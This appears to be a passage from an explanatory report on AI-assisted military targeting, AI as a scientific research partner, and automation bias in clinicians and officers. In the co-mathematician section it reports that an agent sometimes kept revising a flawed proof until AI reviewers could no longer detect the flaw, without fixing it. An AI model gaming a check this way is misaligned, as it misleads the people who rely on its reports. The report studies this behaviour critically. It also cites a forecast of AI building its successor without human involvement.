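
A single strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting usually harms more civilians or fewer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. He published the analysis with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties from local reports and other sources. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the last row of the table below is derived from them.

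| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to kill or injure civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier share of 1 in 7 represents only about nine of 64 strikes. With so few cases, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

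Other changes could also explain the rise. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly removed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even if the software had no effect.

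The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be better to compare the strikes of April to November 2017, which had looser rules but no Maven, with those of 2018. Even then, we would not know which strikes used the software, because that remains classified.

The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American action over almost 19 years, but the minimum figures for these four years alone add up to 104. The newer analysis presumably includes strikes that are harder to attribute to the United States. At one point the American military had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, according to Somaliland Current's *New data shows the U.S. military is severely undercounting civilian casualties*.

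Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. They are most useful as evidence against the claim that better detection alone will protect civilians.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was inside.

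### Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern the Israeli army's Lavender system in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. The army had reportedly approved the system after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

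The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army hasn't published records of how long officers spent on each file or how often they rejected one. Those records could settle much of this dispute.

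Lavender's errors also explain only part of the civilian deaths. The officers said commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Under such a rule, a strike on a correctly identified man at home could still kill his whole family. People set that limit, and a more accurate system would not have changed it.

### What data would settle the question

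Total civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike:

H = N × h.

If software reduced civilian harm per strike (h) by 30 per cent but let an army carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian harm (H) would rise by 40 per cent. The army could truthfully say that its strikes had become safer, even though it was killing more civilians. Any study should therefore report both harm per strike and total harm.

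To estimate h, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether AI proposed, ranked or checked the target, how old the evidence was, how long people reviewed it, and which rules on civilian deaths applied. They would also need casualty assessments from people who didn't know whether AI was involved. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1 harmful strike in 7 from 1 in 5 takes roughly 680 strikes in each group. There were too few strikes in Somalia, but the American files on the Iran war, which had thousands, may hold enough.

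Civilian deaths are harder to compare than the share of strikes that harm civilians, because a few strikes account for most of the deaths. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by American operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). More than 140 of them died in two strikes in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A study that missed two such strikes would find a much lower average number of deaths per strike.

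Commanders may also use AI for different kinds of target than those they handle without it, so a simple comparison of strikes with and without AI would mislead. An army could reduce this problem by giving a new tool to its units in random order, some earlier than others. It could also test the tool without firing anything, by having some officers review old target files with the software and others review them without it. Researchers would then measure how often each group approved a site that had since become a school, clinic or home.

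Public data on civilian harm are becoming scarcer. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). A test on old files wouldn't depend on those figures, and the Minab file, with its 2019 note left out, would be an obvious one to include.

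## AI as a partner in scientific research

Unlike an officer approving a strike, a researcher can usually test an AI system's suggestion before anyone relies on it. But AI systems now produce suggestions much faster than people can test them.

The table divides research into five stages and shows who does each one in two systems that Google built, one used mainly for biology and one for mathematics.

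| Stage | Laboratory biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Scientist | Mathematician, with the software's help in sharpening it |
| Proposing hypotheses | Software, sometimes with the scientist's ideas | Both |
| Doing the work | People in a laboratory | Mostly software |
| Checking the result | An experiment, which people run | Software first, then the mathematician |
| Judging its worth | Scientists, who also choose what to test | Mathematician |

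### Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents built on Google's language model Gemini. Each agent is the same kind of model with different instructions. They work in a cycle:

1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary prose, with any constraints.
2. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate.
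3. Another criticises each hypothesis, using web search to check whether it is plausible and new.
4. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and ranks them.
5. A fourth rewrites the hypotheses to improve them, and the new versions enter the ranking.

The scientist can add ideas or criticism at any point. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard formula, the chance that A beats B is

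1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. The winner of each comparison gains points, and gains more if the win was unexpected.

A language model picks the winners in Co-Scientist's tournament, whereas in chess the rules determine who won. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that the tournament therefore amounts to one model grading another. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist ran. This shows that it got better at producing what its own judge rates highly, which may not be better science. Experts also ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the experts' preference was slight, since the average across all four systems must be 2.5.

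Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Those three already had some evidence in their favour. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

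A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line, while the same effect in non-leukaemic control cells took 180 nanomolar. That gap is promising because a dose might harm the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would harm the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

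*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues for asking which level of claim such tests support. These support the claim that KIRA6 acts on one kind of leukaemia cell in a dish, but they don't show that it would help a patient, and Gottweis and colleagues call them only an initial viability check. It is also unclear how much the system added, since experts chose which drugs to test. Testing drugs that oncologists had picked without the system would help to show this.

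In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had worked out the answer but not yet published it, so the system couldn't have found it in a published paper. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, which was that the DNA uses the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. However, the microbiologists already knew that their question was worth asking and had an answer, which researchers starting a project don't know.

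### Google's AI co-mathematician

In mathematics, software can propose work and also do most of it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first discusses the problem with the user until she approves a written set of goals. A coordinating agent then assigns each goal to one or more parallel "workstreams", in which other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Each workstream must produce a report, which counts as finished only when every AI reviewer has approved it. If the reviewers keep rejecting the report, the system marks it as unfinished and can ask the user for help.

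The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing generators and relations that those generators obey. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite.

The system created one workstream to prove the statement and one to disprove it. It first produced an attempted proof, in which an AI reviewer found a flaw. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which showed that the answer to the problem was yes. Lackenby generalised the result and added examples, and a final AI review found two minor issues for him to fix.

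This looks like synergy, since the system's strategy had a gap that Lackenby knew how to fill. It also depended on his expertise, because someone who didn't know the area might have taken the reviewer's rejection as final. But this is one success, which the system's developers chose to report, and they say other users found the tool less effective.

The system can also work alone. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, while the Gemini model it is built on scored 19 per cent. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the test. If software can answer nearly any question of this kind that has a definite answer, mathematicians will contribute more by choosing questions and judging answers than by solving problems.

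AI-generated answers can be difficult to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent sometimes keeps revising a flawed argument until AI reviewers can no longer detect the flaw, without fixing it. Human readers can also find such arguments hard to untangle. Mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful reasoning, but language models produce it whether or not the proof works.

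### What happened when agents worked alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents almost all the work of a research project. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain type of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference.

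The agents couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work better than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and compiling the final documents. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled the original authors' early ideas.

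The agents went wrong when their ideas met difficulties. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches, mostly on small or artificial data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

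Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five weaknesses: poor judgement of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. They find no sign that the agents faked results. The agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The study had only five runs, of which two were pilots and one repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That repeat failed in much the same ways, so the problem is not limited to one model. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself, which they disclose. These biases could get a borderline paper rejected, but neither paper was close to acceptance. However, stronger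 models have appeared since, and nobody has yet reported the same test on them.

We can also learn little about human-AI teams from the experiment, because no researcher steered the agents. Most of the failures came from a few decisions, such as whether to trust a small test or when to start again. A supervisor who checked in for an hour a day might have corrected those decisions, much as Lackenby rescued a rejected proof. Testing this would be useful and take little extra work.

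### The cost of checking

Suppose it takes g days of human work to produce a candidate result and c days to check it, and that a share p of candidates turn out to be sound. Then each sound result costs

(g + c) / p

days of work. In an invented example, a proof takes a mathematician 20 days to write and a colleague three days to check, and half of such proofs are correct. Each correct proof then costs 46 days. If software writes the proofs in minutes, the cost falls to six days. But if only one in ten of the software's proofs is correct, it rises to 30, and more than half of the saving has gone.

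Zheng and colleagues give an illustrative example of the same imbalance, in which a system drafts a 20-page proof in minutes and an expert needs days to verify it. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats another writer's comparison of the situation to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

Translating a proof into the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step, can make the proof much easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

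A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator mistakenly requires only one of the two numbers to be prime, the statement becomes trivial, because any such number n equals 2 + (n − 2), and 2 is prime. Lean would correctly accept that one-line proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved. Checking a statement's meaning usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof, though it can be laborious when the statement relies on long definitions.

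Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. KIRA6 has passed one test in cells, but a drug also has to be absorbed, reach the tumour and avoid harming other organs, and only tests in animals and people can show whether it does. Each round of testing takes longer and costs more than the last. AI can help laboratories most by raising p, the share of candidates worth testing, because it does little to shorten the tests.

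### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, roughly one for every 11 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing effort.

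OpenAI has released AI-written math papers whose claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians have not confirmed these claims.

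About 42 per cent of the main results initially had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers have to check the prose for the rest. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

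Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the collection in a day. The true rate among unformalised results could be much higher, or most of the remaining proofs could be sound. Refereeing a random sample of the manuscripts with the usual care would give a far better estimate than waiting for readers to report mistakes in the ones that interest them.

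A correct proof can also be of little use if nobody can follow it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee, who says a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He said it was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. Without a specific error, that answer is weak evidence against the result, but it shows that mathematicians can't simply rely on another model to referee.

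Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Finding them was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers literature search one of AI's most immediate benefits for the field. But OpenAI's staff had announced a discovery before checking the literature.

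An advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their mathematical results and to avoid turning them into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published its computing estimates. It also published the number of problems it had tried, which readers need to interpret its list of successes. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompts helped or repeat the work.

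### Results without understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI can lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and to believe they understand more than they do.

Research in psychology has found that people are bad at separating what they know from what they can get from someone else, so having a knowledgeable source at hand makes them overrate their own understanding. A scientist with a fluent AI system may therefore think she can explain a result when she can only repeat the system's explanation. She may also believe she is considering every plausible hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test, and may treat the system's output as neutral although it reflects the data and choices behind it. If many laboratories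 use the same tools, their scientists will share these blind spots and be less likely to notice them.

Scientists have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Few biologists could build a microscope or derive the statistics they use, but scientists have tested microscopes and statistical methods for decades and know many of the ways they fail. A language model's failures are harder to anticipate, and its next version may fail differently.

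Messeri and Crockett argue from general psychology and do not measure how well scientists understand work they have done with AI. The cases above give mixed evidence. Lackenby understood the proof well enough to repair and extend it, while Lee's colleague knew that he did not understand the manuscript he tried to read. The risk seems greatest when an explanation is clear, well typeset and wrong. A simple study could test this directly by having researchers rate their understanding of a result and then explain it without the software, and comparing those who had used AI with those who had not.

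### More papers on fewer topics

There is more evidence on whether AI narrows the range of research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

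Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. The advantage in papers and citations remained in a comparison of people at similar points early in their careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

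To measure breadth, they used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, with papers on similar topics close together. For a batch of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they found the average position c and then the distance from c to the most remote paper:

knowledge extent = max over i of ‖pᵢ − c‖.

Across many batches, the median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not, and it was smaller in all six disciplines. AI papers also clustered more tightly around a few problems. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on similar problems without building on each other's work.

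The 4.63 per cent figure is a distance, not a count of lost topics, and the single most unusual paper in each batch determines it. It compares papers in two groups, and the AI group is less than 1 per cent of the whole, so it doesn't show that science in general has become narrower. The natural explanation is that researchers apply AI where data are plentiful, and data-rich areas do attract more of it. If so, the narrowing could grow as AI spreads, because scientists who want more papers and citations have a reason to avoid questions with little data.

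Most of these papers used older methods that find patterns in data, and the evidence on language models is still preliminary. A system like Co-Scientist could have the opposite effect because it can connect distant fields. Its suggestions for treating liver scarring included a cancer drug, which reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. But if thousands of laboratories use the same model to rank their hypotheses, they may test similar ones.

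### Whose discovery is it?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual one. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

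Nobody yet knows what the new system does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key results with Claude while using it for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access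 to them.

Who found the pattern first is a separate question from whether Claude found it independently. If Mestre's account is right, his group was first, and his drafts and dated files could establish that. It is harder to find out whether Claude reached the result independently, because the evidence is in Anthropic's training records and the agents' logs, and Anthropic's report didn't give the exact prompts. No public evidence shows that the company used Mestre's work, and two groups searching similar databases could well notice the same pattern. But Mestre has no way to verify the company's denial.

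OpenAI faces a similar complaint. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge accused it of using their data and ideas in its work on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies. Such disputes will probably become more common as researchers put unpublished ideas into software whose makers also announce discoveries. An independent auditor with access to the training data could settle some of them. Journals' authorship rules, discussed in the section on accountability, can't be used to determine where an idea came from.

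### Projections

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed someone to intervene. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

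Anthropic projected in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks. People would then define the tasks and judge the results. But task length may be the wrong measure. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days and used less than half of their model budget. They needed to recognise that an approach was failing, and more time would not have helped them do that.

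The boldest of these forecasts comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He and the two companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but they also see unreleased models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers, which should give outsiders some evidence well before 2028.

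All three projections concern research on AI itself, where an agent can run its own experiments on a computer. They may also hold for much of mathematics, although mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems matter and understand the proofs. In biology, an automated researcher could propose a hundred new leukaemia drugs overnight, but someone would still have to grow the cells to test them, and a trial in patients would take years.

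## Why people accept wrong machine advice, and what helps

A radiologist or targeting officer, unlike a laboratory scientist, usually has to accept or reject the machine's answer without testing it first. They can over-rely on the machine by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. A measure that reduces one error can easily increase the other, so researchers need to count both.

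### Measuring both failures

Suppose a doctor answers a question, sees the machine's answer and may then revise her own. Let s be how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the machine is right. Let r be how often she keeps her right answer when the machine is wrong. In the three-digit codes of Campagner and colleagues, which record whether her first answer, the machine's answer and her final answer were right,

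s = P(011) / [P(011) + P(010)] and r = P(101) / [P(101) + P(100)].

A doctor who always follows the machine has s = 1 and r = 0, and one who never follows it has s = 0 and r = 1. On yes-or-no questions, a doctor who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores 0.5 on both. All three have s + r = 1, so a total above 1 means that a doctor can to some extent tell right advice from wrong. In the four clinical studies where doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone, s was about 0.33 and r about 0.86, a total of about 1.19, so those doctors were somewhat better than chance at judging advice.

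An overall gain in accuracy can hide the errors that software introduces. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that software raised the accuracy of doctors in specialist training by 2.6 percentage points. It led them to change 4.1 per cent of all diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5 per cent from right to wrong, or about three new errors for every eight corrected.

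Neither s nor r covers errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Radiologists may have made such errors in the PRAIM study if they looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal".

### Why people go along with a wrong answer

People search less carefully for errors they rarely find. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and a radiologist catches 30 per cent of them, so 14 remain. A better version makes only 10 errors, but she now checks less carefully and catches 10 per cent, so 9 remain. The number of uncaught errors falls by only about a third, even though the machine makes half as many.

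If the machine makes E errors and she catches a share c of them, E × (1 − c) remain. In the example, the upgrade was bound to help because at most 10 errors could remain. But if she had been catching 60 per cent of the original 20, only 8 would have remained before the upgrade, and it would have left her patients slightly worse off. Halving a machine's errors can increase the number left uncaught only if people were already catching more than half of them.

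Checking less can also be reasonable because it saves time. If an independent check takes five minutes and the machine is wrong once in 50 cases, a radiologist spends 250 minutes per error she could find, or 500 minutes if the machine is wrong once in 100.

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of studies of physicians' attitudes, found 18 studies in which most respondents said that a physician who disagreed with an AI system would rely on their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. Consulting a colleague takes more time than accepting the system's advice, and is harder to arrange in a busy clinic than survey answers suggest.

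Fear of blame may add to the pressure to agree with the machine, though the experiments below did not measure this. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If a strike goes wrong, an officer who let the software's recommendation stand can blame the software, while one who overruled it has to defend her own decision.

The machine's answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point that influences which evidence people look for. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study, one physician said that a system's prediction "immediately gives me a direction in which I think". *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes an experiment in which physicians accepted correct advice more readily than they rejected incorrect advice, which suggests that they looked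 for evidence supporting the advice they were given.

Anchoring on AI output can change people's confidence as well as their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first impression. They may have become surer of a diagnosis without looking at the image again.

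People often learn of their errors too late, like the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Even quick feedback may not be enough if the machine's advice determines which outcomes people see.

### Physicians who saw the contrary evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

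The classification of patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive did not predict who would benefit from the drug. The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either in the second. In the lower rows of the table, the first figure is for the highly sensitive group and the second is for the less sensitive group.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
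| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness, as physicians judged it (0–100) | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |
| Correct judgement | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

In the first experiment, following the label produced evidence that seemed to support it. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, against 48 per cent of the others, only because more of the highly sensitive group received the drug. A physician could discover the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

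In the second experiment, she had to compare treated with untreated patients. But she typically left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and most patients recovered anyway, so the useless drug appeared to work.

Only the first experiment measured physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither made a clear difference, which suggests that enthusiasts are not the only ones at risk of accepting wrong advice.

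The setting was artificial, however. Physicians had no medical history and no knowledge of the disease, so they had little besides the label to go on, and nobody told them the system was untested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so some of their trust was sensible. Their final judgements are harder to defend, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

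Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same result among members of the public, using a classification that was not presented as AI-generated. The problem therefore seems to be that people trust labels in general, whether or not they come from a machine.

### Who is misled most easily

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest figures on experience, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

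| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column above what radiologists would achieve unaided. A system that is wrong 12 times in 40 is also much less accurate than any a hospital should buy.

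A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern among nine readers who looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but the result supports the idea that skill at the task gives some protection.

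Knowledge of AI may matter too. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

With other factors held equal, people with the least background in AI switched after 20 per cent of AI recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

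Those rates don't directly measure bias, because a switch can be an improvement. The share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, is more informative. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. But people who know about AI may differ in other ways that make them better at the task. Few participants had a strong background in AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

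Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. The cadets had trained in warfighting and AI, but they had also done much better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but cadets and civilians differ in too many other ways to conclude that training caused it.

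Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet the civilian sample contains 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 or so expected if they had kept every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did include rounds where the advice agreed with the person, many of these "rejections" came from people who kept an answer that was already right.

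### Answering first, or having to wait

Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice means they must read every case in full without help. It probably reduces over-reliance, but partly by making people more stubborn, judging by the physicians who worked this way in Campagner and colleagues' collection and in Everett and colleagues' trial.

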